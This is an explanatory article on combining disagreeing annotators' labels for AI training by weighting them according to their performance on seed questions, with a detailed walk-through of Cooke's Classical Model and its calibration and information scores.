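# Weighting disagreeing annotators in AI training labels by demonstrated expertise

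## Why annotators disagree and what weighting them means

Annotators are people who label, compare or explain examples so that developers can train AI systems on the answers. Developers often give the same example to several annotators, whose answers often differ. Someone must then choose an aggregation rule, which combines the answers into a single label or probability. The simplest rules count every answer equally. Weighting by demonstrated expertise includes some questions with known answers, and gives more weight to the other answers of annotators who do well on them.

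The best-developed version of this weighting comes from risk analysis, not machine learning. Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed it in 1988, and it later became known as the Classical Model. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that analysts have since applied it in fields as far apart as volcanology and investment banking. Whether it suits AI training depends a good deal on why annotators disagree.

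### How human answers reach a model

The simplest kind of human annotation is a class label. An annotator marks a chatbot's reply "safe" or "unsafe", and a classifier learns to predict the label. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, was trained on labels of this kind.

In a pairwise preference, the annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal reply from scratch, which is part of its appeal in the account of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method in their title, usually shortened to RLHF, starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators compare pairs of replies. The developer uses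 the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score r. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two replies have equal scores, choices split evenly between them, and if reply A scores 2 points higher, about 88% of choices go to A. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

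*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation as a separate step between the annotators' rankings and the reward model. Any information the developer discards in this step is unavailable to all later stages.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked each annotator to justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. These comments help train generative reward models, which write a critique of both replies before choosing one. A model choosing between only two replies can easily pick the right one for bad reasons, and ordinary training rewards it anyway. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use human critiques to teach a second model which points a sound critique should cover, then reward the generative reward model for covering them. Human critiques are expensive, and only 12,000 of the 60,000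 comparisons in their training mix had one.

### What can lie behind a split vote

In an invented case, a person who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot replies that a normal dose is fine for a few days, with food. Of the four annotators who label the reply, three are generalists with broad health training, and they mark it "safe". The fourth, a specialist in clinical pharmacology, marks it "unsafe" and writes that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood. This is a target case, meaning an example that the organisers want labelled and whose correct answer they do not know in advance.

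Should the specialist prevail? That depends on what produced the split, and the votes alone don't reveal it.

The generalists may have been careless, approving anything fluent and polite. Carelessness is a real problem in paid annotation. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency is probably honest uncertainty about borderline items.

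The generalists may instead have read carefully but not known about lithium. Missing knowledge is hard to spot because people who lack it can be satisfied with a wrong answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers at least as highly, on average, as answers from doctors. Trained people have gaps too. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared two sets of grades for diabetic damage in eye photographs: the majority vote of three ophthalmologists, and grades that three retina specialists had settled by discussion. The two differed on 193 images. The most common cause, at 36%, was that the ophthalmologists' majority had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. This is close to the lithium case, except that the study had as many specialists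 as ophthalmologists, while the pharmacologist is outnumbered three to one.

Alternatively, all four annotators may know the same pharmacology but read the instructions differently. "Safe" might mean safe for most adults, or safe for this particular person. Krause and colleagues found this problem even among the retina specialists, some of whom counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters as grounds for referral, although the protocol set the limit at one. The specialists resolved the difference through discussion, but clearer instructions would presumably have resolved it with less effort.

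Lastly, the annotators may hold different values. The specialist may think a small chance of poisoning outweighs the convenience of a quick answer, while the generalists worry more about people in pain whom chatbots keep sending away. Jafari and colleagues found something like this when three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to mental-health messages. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a reliability scale where 0.40 is a common minimum, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they had coherent but incompatible outlooks, from putting safety first to keeping the person engaged. More training would not obviously resolve these differences. Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and Jafari and colleagues present them as proof that such disagreement exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

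In practice, the causes of disagreement are hard to separate. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which had clinicians judge chatbot conversations with simulated teenagers, reports agreement of 0.55 among three of them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It attributes the shortfall to real differences in clinical judgment about when a criterion applies, but that judgment depends partly on how the criterion is worded.

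*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from people's own beliefs and experience. Disagreement caused by missing knowledge fits neither category well. Generalists with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors aren't random, but nobody would want to preserve them as a perspective. Expertise weighting can help most with this kind of disagreement, because adding more generalists does not fix it.

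Differences in knowledge perhaps don't explain very much of the disagreement in everyday chatbot data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. The most common causes were matters of taste, such as length and format, and ambiguous prompts. Errors in the replies, where knowledge plainly counts, figured in 14% and 24% of the disagreements, respectively. Knowledge should matter more for medical labels than for recipes and poems, but developers cannot assume that it does.

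### Seed questions

Developers usually check annotation quality by measuring how far annotators agree. But agreement compares annotators only with one another, so it can be high even when the labels are poor. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that classified television programmes by type of violence and trained its labellers intensively to be consistent. The labellers agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

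Developers can also raise agreement by filtering annotations after collecting them. NVIDIA's dataset has a very high agreement score, 0.89, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to removing outlying annotations and samples with large disagreements. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, agreement was 0.878 for the filtered preference labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 from the unfiltered annotations. The comparison is rough because the two figures are based on different rating questions, but the gap is wide.

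*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that labels can be reliable, meaning consistent, without being valid measures of what they are meant to capture. It also discusses giving the same item to the same annotator twice. This would help catch careless generalists, but not those who lack the relevant knowledge and will wrongly answer "safe" both times.

A seed question, also called a gold, control or calibration question, can reveal both. The organisers know its answer or will soon learn it, and they use it to score annotators. Colson and Cooke add that a good seed question comes from the annotators' own field and that the annotators should not have the answer available. *2.2.1 Questions of interest and calibration questions*, a page from TU Delft's course on the method, gives the ideal case as data that come out soon after the experts have answered.

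For the lithium panel, seeds might be earlier chatbot replies about drug interactions on which the clinical evidence is settled, mixed in with the ordinary cases. Suppose the specialist gets 18 of 20 right and the generalists get about 12 each. The organisers now have some evidence, independent of the disputed vote, about who knows drug interactions. They can also compare aggregation rules by scoring the combined answers on the same seeds.

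Companies that hire annotators online have long used such questions; *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) calls them a fundamental and widely used form of quality control. But a question that catches idlers is not always one that finds experts. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that seeds for preference data should look like ordinary items and have nearly certain answers. One of their models shows why certainty matters. Suppose an annotator pays attention with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin, and that attentive people choose reply A with probability p. The annotator then chooses A with probability

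θp + (1 − θ)/2

If attentive people split evenly, p is 1/2 and the expression equals 1/2 whatever θ is, so the organisers learn nothing about effort. If p is 1, the expression ranges from 1/2 for someone who always guesses to 1 for someone who always pays attention.

However, a seed question that every attentive person gets right measures only attention. To find an expert, such as a pharmacologist, organisers need questions that have a firm answer key but are hard for the annotators, and these are scarcer.

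It is worth measuring annotators' expertise because diplomas are only a loose guide to it. In the study by Krause and colleagues, individual ophthalmologists scored between 0.80 and 0.84 against the agreed grades, and individual retina specialists scored between 0.82 and 0.91. The specialists were better as a group, but the ranges overlap, even though the specialists had set the agreed grades themselves.

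### One reply, different training data

Here is what the developer would store for the lithium reply under different rules. The 60% is made up for illustration.

| Rule | What goes into the training data |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | "safe" |
| Weighted vote, with the specialist holding 60% of the influence | "unsafe", or a 60% probability of "unsafe" |
| Keep both answers | three "safe" labels and one "unsafe", with any explanations |

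A classifier trained on the first row will tend to allow similar advice, and one trained on the second will tend to block it. A developer who counts annotators equally could also record a 25% probability of "unsafe" instead of the majority label, which would preserve some record of the dissent.

Preference data can lose the trace completely. Wang and colleagues collected three to five annotations for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and averaged those. Had the lithium panel been comparing the reassuring reply with one that said to ask a pharmacist first, a lone strong vote for the pharmacist would have dropped out before the averaging began. (They did recruit people with relevant degrees for scientific questions, which helps, though a degree in medicine is not a degree in pharmacology.)

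Some projects mix the rules. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), which concerns mental-health chatbots, used two raters. Where they differed, it took the more experienced rater's label as the reference and kept the other as an alternate. This is the most extreme form of expertise weighting, since one rater's label gets all the weight, and it relies on experience instead of a test. Keeping every answer achieves little if the model cannot represent a split. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on all the individual annotations, and the models still favoured one reply on divisive pairs about as firmly as on pairs where people agreed.

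### Four positions and two questions of fact

Advocates of performance weighting would weight each annotator by their performance on seed questions. The Classical Model scores that performance by multiplying a calibration score by an information score. Defenders of equal weights would count all four annotators the same, because they doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough for unequal weights to help. Others would do without seed questions and infer each annotator's reliability from the pattern of answers across many cases, an approach that Xu and Jurgens trace to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. Perspectivists would not look for a single correct answer in every case, and neither would Coyne when annotators represent the public.

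This dispute is partly about what labels are for, which no experiment will settle. The rest depends on two factual questions. The first is whether people who do well on seed questions also do well on new questions in the same field. Luck alone can produce sizable gaps in seed scores. If two annotators are both right 70% of the time, their scores on a set of 20 seeds will differ by three or more nearly two times in five. The second is whether seed performance reflects expertise on the cases that need labels. Someone may know every drug interaction in the textbook and still be no better than the generalists at judging what a chatbot should tell a person with a sore back.

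## Weighting by tested performance: Cooke's Classical Model

Risk analysts often need numbers that nobody can measure in time for a decision, such as how much radioactive material would settle on the ground after a reactor accident, or how likely a dike is to fail. They ask experts, who disagree, and must then combine the answers into one estimate. Cooke designed the Classical Model for this job. The model's name refers to classical hypothesis testing, which supplies its main score. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that had used the model by then. Their 521 experts had stated about 67,000 probability distributions, on subjects from nuclear accidents to falls from ladders.

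### Agreeing on the method before the answer

Cooke aims for what he calls rational consensus, whereas other panels may aim to survey expert opinion or give each interest group its share of influence. Under rational consensus, the group agrees on how to combine its answers before anyone knows the result. Members don't have to adopt the result as their own belief, but anyone who rejects it afterwards has to identify a requirement of scientific method that the procedure broke.

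Cooke proposes four such requirements:

- Accountability: reviewers can inspect all the data and reproduce the results. Analysts publish the answers, the true values and the scores. They also publish the experts' names, but not who gave which answer.
- Empirical control: the experts' numbers have to face a test against reality, which is the purpose of the seed questions.
- Neutrality: the method should encourage experts to state what they really believe.
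- Fairness: nobody judges the experts before the test results are in, so they all start equal.

The classical model depends mainly on empirical control. Cooke and Goossens defend this principle by arguing that expert judgment is useful when related measurements exist but the needed one doesn't. For example, toxicity researchers can't test a poison on people, but they have results for other species. By contrast, nobody convenes a panel on the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or on the wishes of a god, because there is no relevant science. The related measurements can supply seed questions. If an analyst can't find any seed questions, Cooke and Goossens concede that the panel can't reach rational consensus and should pursue a different aim.

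Once seed questions exist, the case for using them to weight experts is hard to dismiss. Suppose one expert was confidently wrong on every question the organisers could check, and another was accurate and precise. Equal weights would give both the same influence on the questions the organisers can't check. Anyone who defends equal weights here has to believe that the test was irrelevant or that the gap was luck. Either is possible, but needs evidence.

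### Three numbers per question

Experts in a Classical Model study give probability estimates instead of voting or picking a label. For each question, they usually give three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their uncertainty. The pharmacologist from the earlier example, asked how much a week of ibuprofen raises blood lithium levels, might answer 5%, 20% and 60%. That would mean a 5% chance that the true figure is below 5%, a 50% chance that it is below 20%, and a 5% chance that it is above 60%. Experts answer the seed questions and the target questions in the same format.

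A fictional case in TU Delft's *3.7.3 The calibration score of the DM (2)* shows how the scoring works. Three experts answer five questions about how intelligence in primary school children relates to other traits and to success in life. Here are their percentiles, with the true values.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 24 | 11 | 68 | 47 | 31 |
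| Expert A | 2, 5, 7 | 12, 13, 15 | 87, 89, 92 | 2, 5, 8 | 48, 50, 52 |
| Expert B | 20, 23, 34 | 8, 10, 11 | 60, 70, 90 | 20, 35, 45 | 30, 35, 40 |
| Expert C | 20, 25, 28 | 10, 13, 15 | 65, 67, 70 | 42, 44, 46 | 32, 33, 35 |

Expert A is very sure and misses every time, often by a long way. B mostly gives wide ranges that contain the truth. C gives narrower ranges, which contain the truth three times and miss it by a small margin twice.

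### The calibration score

Three percentiles cut the scale into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into those intervals, over many questions, in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts where the true values actually fell and writes the shares as s. A true value equal to a percentile belongs to the interval below it, so B's answer to question 2 counts as a hit in the third interval. The shares are:

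- A: (0.6, 0, 0, 0.4)
- B: (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)
- C: (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2)

The next step measures how far s is from p. The Classical Model uses relative information, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An interval with no true values in it contributes zero. The total is zero when s matches p exactly and grows as they move apart. The analyst multiplies it by 2M, where M is the number of seed questions. For B, with five seeds, this gives

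10 × [0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] = 1.83

The same sum comes to 3.45 for C and 23.2 for A.

If an expert is perfectly calibrated and the seeds are independent, this quantity roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the expert's result. B scores 0.608, which means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as B about 61% of the time. C scores 0.327, and A scores 0.00004.

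The calibration score is a p-value, which analysts use here only to measure how well the data fit the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are correct. A high score is therefore good, whereas a researcher testing a drug hopes for a low p-value. Analysts don't formally reject any expert at this stage.

The score also ignores the distance between the expert's middle estimate and the truth, which most people would call accuracy. Seed questions may be in metres, percentages or deaths per year, and there is no obvious way to average errors across such units. Counting how many true values fall in each of the expert's intervals avoids this problem.

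### The information score

An expert can capture the true values by giving very wide ranges, but such ranges don't help anyone make a decision. The information score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are.

For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% of its width at both ends. The expert's probability is spread evenly inside each of the four intervals, and the analyst compares the result with a flat distribution over the whole range:

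I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the range that interval k takes up. On question 4, the smallest value is 2 and the largest is 47, so the extended range runs from −2.5 to 51.5, a width of 54. Expert C puts 90% of the probability between 42 and 46, a small part of that range, and scores 2.07, while B spreads the same 90% between 20 and 45 and scores 0.47. Averaged over the five questions, the information scores are 1.418 for A, 0.558 for B and 1.354 for C.

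A has the highest information score of the three because the true values affect that score only by helping to set the range. An expert can raise the score just by moving the percentiles closer together.

The information score depends on more than the width of an expert's range. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two experts on a scale from 0 to 100. One answers 40, 50 and 60. The other answers 15, 17 and 75, a range three times as wide, but gets practically the same score because that expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the other experts' answers, since one wild estimate stretches the scale and makes everyone else look more informative. Analysts therefore can't properly compare information scores between studies.

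### From scores to a combined answer

The combined score is the calibration score times the information score, provided that the calibration score reaches a cutoff α. Below the cutoff, the expert gets zero. Each expert's weight is their share of the panel's total:

wₑ = CₑIₑ / Σ CI, counting only experts with C ≥ α

With no cutoff, the fictional panel comes out like this.

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
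|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Expert B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| Expert C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 0.566 |

C gets more weight than B because C's information score is about 2.4 times as high, which more than makes up for a calibration score a little over half of B's.

Calibration still dominates the product, as the method's developers say, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. A is the typical case, in which the most informative expert on the panel ends up with practically no influence. Information decides the order only among people whose calibration is roughly similar, as it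 is for B and C. Cooke deliberately chose a measure of information that changes slowly, so that confidence could not make up for bad calibration.

The gap between B and C is also less reliable than it looks, because their interval counts differ by a single answer. If C's lowest percentile on question 5 had been 30 instead of 32, C's calibration score would have been 0.41 instead of 0.33. TU Delft uses five questions only to keep the arithmetic short, and a real study would use more.

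The last step is to average the experts' probability distributions with these weights:

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x)

The analyst averages the experts' whole distributions, not their percentiles, then reads new percentiles from the combined distribution. The next table compares this combination with one that gives each expert a weight of one third.

| Question | True value | Performance weights | Equal weights |
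|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20.0, 24.5, 33.1 | 2.6, 21.8, 32.4 |
| 2 | 11 | 8.2, 10.9, 14.9 | 8.3, 12.2, 14.9 |
| 3 | 68 | 60.8, 67.6, 87.9 | 61.4, 71.1, 91.6 |
| 4 | 47 | 21.0, 42.8, 46.0 | 2.6, 34.3, 45.8 |
| 5 | 31 | 30.3, 33.5, 39.8 | 30.7, 35.3, 51.6 |

On questions 1 and 4, A's very low estimates lower the bottom of the equal-weight range to 2.6. Performance weighting removes that effect almost entirely, although both combinations still miss the true value on question 4. The analyst can score each combination as if it were another expert. The performance-weighted combination gets a calibration score of 0.61, and the equal-weight combination gets 0.41. This comparison is biased toward performance weighting because the analyst used the same five questions to set the weights and to score the combinations.

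### Letting the weights vary by question

The weights above are global, meaning each expert has one weight for the whole study. Item weights use the expert's information score on each question instead of the average, while the calibration score stays the same.

In the TU Delft example, B would get about 83% of the weight on question 2, where B's answer is much more concentrated than C's, but about 11% on question 3, where B gives a very wide range. This is appealing because experts can reduce their own influence when they know less by spreading their percentiles. A pharmacologist who knew lithium well but had never studied children's doses could show that difference within one questionnaire.

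Item weighting works only if experts give wider ranges when they know less, and the evidence is mixed. In the 74 professional studies Hanea and Nane examined, item weights gave a more informative combination than global weights in 57%, but a better calibrated one in only 21% and a higher combined score in 41%. Cooke reports, on anecdotal evidence, that item weights do better as experts get more training in stating probabilities. Analysts generally use global weights unless item weights do markedly better on the seed questions.

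### Why there is a cutoff

Neutrality requires that experts gain nothing by misreporting their beliefs. A score meets this requirement if it is what statisticians call strictly proper, meaning that a person gets the best expected score only by stating their true beliefs.

The usual proper scores grade each answer separately and add up the grades. Cooke argues that they are unsuitable for weighting people, because rewarding honesty isn't the same as rewarding quality. If someone gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses, any score that grades the tosses one by one gives the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. But 100 heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence that the probabilities were wrong. The Classical Model grades the whole set of answers together, so its score can reflect that pattern.

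If an expert's weight is just the product of calibration and information, however, the expert could in principle make up for terrible calibration with extremely precise answers, because information has no upper limit and the calibration score on a fixed number of questions never quite reaches zero. This problem is mostly theoretical, since Expert A would need an information score above 12,000 to catch up with C, and real scores rarely exceed 4. The cutoff rules it out anyway, because an expert whose calibration score is below α gets no weight. Cooke proved that the product with a cutoff is asymptotically strictly proper, which means that over a long series of questions, experts maximise their expected weight by giving honest percentiles.

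The theorem's incentive to be honest is asymptotic, so it is less exact in a real study with ten seeds. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, half above the expert's medians and half below, gets a calibration score of 0.55. If one true value instead falls below its range and another falls above, the score rises to 0.83, because a calibrated expert should miss about one value in ten.

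The theory demands a cutoff but doesn't say where to put it. Analysts have three options:

- They can try each expert's calibration score as the cutoff and keep the one whose combination has the best combined score on the seeds. This is called optimisation.
- They can fix a conventional threshold, usually 0.05 or 0.01.
- They can set it so low that everybody keeps some weight. If they decide on this after seeing the results, the score is no longer strictly proper.

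Optimisation tends to leave only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert got all the weight. Clients find this alarming. The standard reply is that zero weight doesn't make an expert's knowledge worthless, since the experts with weight have usually supplied it already. Experts with zero weight also help to set the range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets and sea level in which only two experts had weight. Removing a third, whose weight was zero, cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

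An analyst could instead search directly for the weights that perform best on the seeds. Cooke and Goossens report that on real data these weights often bear little relation to how well each person did, and that they would give experts an incentive to distort their answers. The cutoff prevents this by removing people strictly from the bottom of the calibration ranking. In a study of office rents, the best combination would have included the first- and third-ranked portfolio managers but not the second, which the rules did not allow. The cutoff also makes the results somewhat unstable. When the analysts dropped each of the 16 seeds in turn, the combined distribution changed substantially in eight cases, by about as much as the experts differed among themselves.

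Optimisation also does not always give the best result, even by the model's own scoring. In a defence study with 13 seed questions, three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score, and their combination scored worse than any of them alone. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlation between the experts' answers caused this, but the exact mechanism is unclear.

### How real experts score

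Most experts are poorly calibrated, even on questions in or near their own field. Of 322 professionals in studies before 2006, 73% had a calibration score below 0.05, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject the hypothesis that the experts' probabilities were right. Experts are usually overconfident, so the true value falls outside their 90% range far more than 10% of the time.

Combinations of experts do much better than individuals. Hanea and Nane scored 222 combinations from 74 studies, and only 6.7% fell below 0.05. But a third of the 222 used equal weights, which means much of the improvement comes from combining experts, whatever the weights.

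The further gain from performance weights is mostly in precision. Cooke found that across 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, performance weights beat equal weights on calibration in 45, on information in 56 and on the combined score in 53. These comparisons all reuse the questions that set the weights. They show that the method does what it was built to do, but a fair test needs other questions, and those results come later. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that no theorem guarantees an advantage and that the argument has to rest on experience.

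### How much to read into one score

A typical study has about ten seeds, which is very few for a chi-square test. A textbook rule is that each interval should have at least five expected observations. With ten seeds, the two outer intervals have an expected count of only half an observation each. Hanea and Nane show by simulation that the true distribution of the test statistic is then quite far from the chi-square curve. The two match well with 100 seeds, but that is too many questions to ask a panel.

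The small number of seeds also caps the score. Ten true values cannot be split into shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and the closest possible split, (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), gives a score of 0.83. A perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds.

Differences between good calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical answers to ten questions, except that one gets four medians exactly right. This more accurate expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median in the interval below it, and four such values unbalance the counts across intervals. Hanea and Nane conclude that any score above a threshold such as 0.05 shows good calibration, and that analysts shouldn't rank the experts who pass it by their scores.

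This advice is hard to reconcile with the method, which computes weights from the exact scores. If those two experts were equally informative, one would get about twice the other's influence for no good reason. Ten seed questions can separate an Expert A from everybody else, but they provide little evidence about how B and C compare.

More seed questions help, but they take time and tire the experts. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and he still defends ten as a compromise that is enough to detect large differences between experts, which most panels have. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, in a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. They say their figures come from practice, not from research on how experts tire. All these recommendations apply to quantities on a continuous scale. Cooke also proposed a version for discrete outcomes, but it needs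 many more seed questions and has rarely been used.

The number of seeds can also mislead, because the chi-square calculation treats them as independent. Suppose ten seeds ask about the same economic indicator in ten regions, and an unexpected recession hits all ten. The true values all fall on the same side of everybody's estimates, so the calculation counts one surprise as ten errors. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) ran simulations in which the standard score put up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts below 0.05, where only 5% should be. Calleo also found that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

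Adding similar questions doesn't solve this problem. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Dependence between seeds affects the weights as well as the scores. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies on the assumption that each seed was worth only 50% to 80% of an independent one. More than 5% of the optimised weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies, depending on the percentage assumed. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they require an estimate of how strongly the seeds depend on one another, and conclusions about individual experts change with that estimate. The same problem could easily arise with drug-interaction seeds, where ten questions about one class of drug may all depend on a single fact.

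### Other ways to score calibration

The chi-square score records which interval a true value fell into but not where in the interval, so a near miss and a large miss count the same. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, tested whether a finer measure would do better. They applied five scoring rules to 6,864 estimates by 530 experts in 49 studies. They also simulated experts who were overconfident, underconfident or prone to guessing too high.

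All four alternatives start by locating each true value within the expert's distribution, for example at the 30th percentile. For a calibrated expert, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the actual spread and an even one. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps along the whole scale, and the Anderson–Darling test does the same with extra weight on the two ends. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead scores each answer separately and then combines the scores.

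| Scoring rule | Experts scoring above 0.05 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 27% | Ignores position within an interval |
| CRPS | 32% | Misses one-sided errors and favours underconfidence |
| Anderson–Darling | 46% | Depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tails |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | Lenient on overconfidence |
| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | Lenient on overconfidence |

The finer measures depend on how probability is spread between and beyond the three percentiles each expert gave. The experts didn't provide this, so the analyst has to assume a shape. The table uses the Classical Model's usual assumption of an even spread within each interval. When Rongen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve instead, the share of experts above 0.05 on the Anderson–Darling test fell from 46% to 17%. The chi-square figure stayed at 27% because it doesn't depend on the assumed shape.

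CRPS performed worst. Experts get the best score when the true values are all close to the experts' medians, which happens when their ranges are too wide. A well-calibrated expert could therefore score better by overstating their uncertainty, which violates neutrality.

Rongen and colleagues then built weights from each rule and graded the resulting combinations with all the others. Without optimisation, the choice of rule made little difference, except for CRPS. With optimisation, weights tuned to the chi-square score did significantly worse under the other rules, as did weights tuned to the other rules when graded by chi-square. Different experts come out on top under different rules, so an optimised panel of one or two experts partly reflects the choice of statistic. That seems a good reason to prefer a plain 0.05 cutoff, which keeps more experts in and, they note, often lowers performance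 very little.

Every rule except CRPS rated performance weights above equal weights for calibration, though again on the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent test of his method. He and his coauthors keep chi-square as the default, mainly because it makes the fewest assumptions, and name Anderson–Darling as the alternative most worth testing further.

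## Performance weights for class labels and preference comparisons

The Classical Model scores experts by where the true values fall among their percentile estimates. An annotator who marks a chatbot's reply "unsafe" gives no percentiles, so this scoring cannot be applied directly. Organisers can ask for a probability with each label, which allows a version of Cooke's two scores, or accept plain votes and use the seed questions to work out how much weight to give each one.

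### Scoring stated probabilities

Cooke's discrete version of the model has people sort cases into probability bins. In the form that Hanea and Nane describe in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (2019), there are ten bins, which stand for 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An annotator who thinks a reply is between 80% and 90% likely to be unsafe puts it in the 85% bin. For each bin, the analyst then compares the stated probability p with s, the share of seeds in the bin that really were unsafe:

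I(s, p) = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

The analyst multiplies each bin's result by twice the number of seeds in the bin and adds up the products. As in the percentile version, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, one for each bin.

Entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is, takes the place of the old information score. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, measure informativeness as the average distance of a person's answers from 50%. For a single answer p, that distance is

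ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is 0 for an answer of 50%, 0.27 for 85% and 0.49 for 95%.

Both scores are still necessary. Suppose half the seeds are unsafe. An annotator who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but tells the organisers only the base rate, which they already know. The information score is zero, so the product of the two scores is zero. An annotator who always answers 5% or 95% gets a high information score, but if the answers are bad, a very low calibration score makes the product small, as with Expert A earlier.

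This protection fails when one class is rare. If 5% of the seeds are unsafe, an annotator can put every reply in the 5% bin without reading any of them. That annotator is perfectly calibrated and also gets an information score of 0.49, the highest for any bin. This happens because information is measured from a neutral point of 50%. Organisers can avoid this by measuring it from the actual base rate, or by choosing seeds that are half safe and half unsafe.

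The calibration score also needs far more seeds than the percentile version. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that each bin should have at least four expected cases of each outcome. The 5% bin alone would need 80 seeds, and all ten bins together would need 288.

With fewer seeds the score can be badly wrong. Suppose an annotator puts ten seeds in the 95% bin and ten in the 5% bin, and is wrong about two in each. Claims made with 95% confidence were right only 80% of the time, which is serious overconfidence, but the calibration score is 0.85. The eight empty bins cause most of this leniency, because they add nothing to the total but still count as degrees of freedom. With two degrees of freedom instead of ten, the score would be 0.06.

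Hanea and Nane propose a score that compares the total number of events with the total that the person's probabilities imply. The score's distribution is exact, so it doesn't depend on a large sample. But errors in opposite directions cancel out. The overconfident annotator would get a perfect 1, because their answers imply ten unsafe replies among the 20 seeds and there were ten. Hanea and Nane tried the score on 84 people from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. For some people, including some who had answered more than 20 questions, it differed by more than 0.7 from a simulation-based version of Cooke's score. They say their score needs more work.

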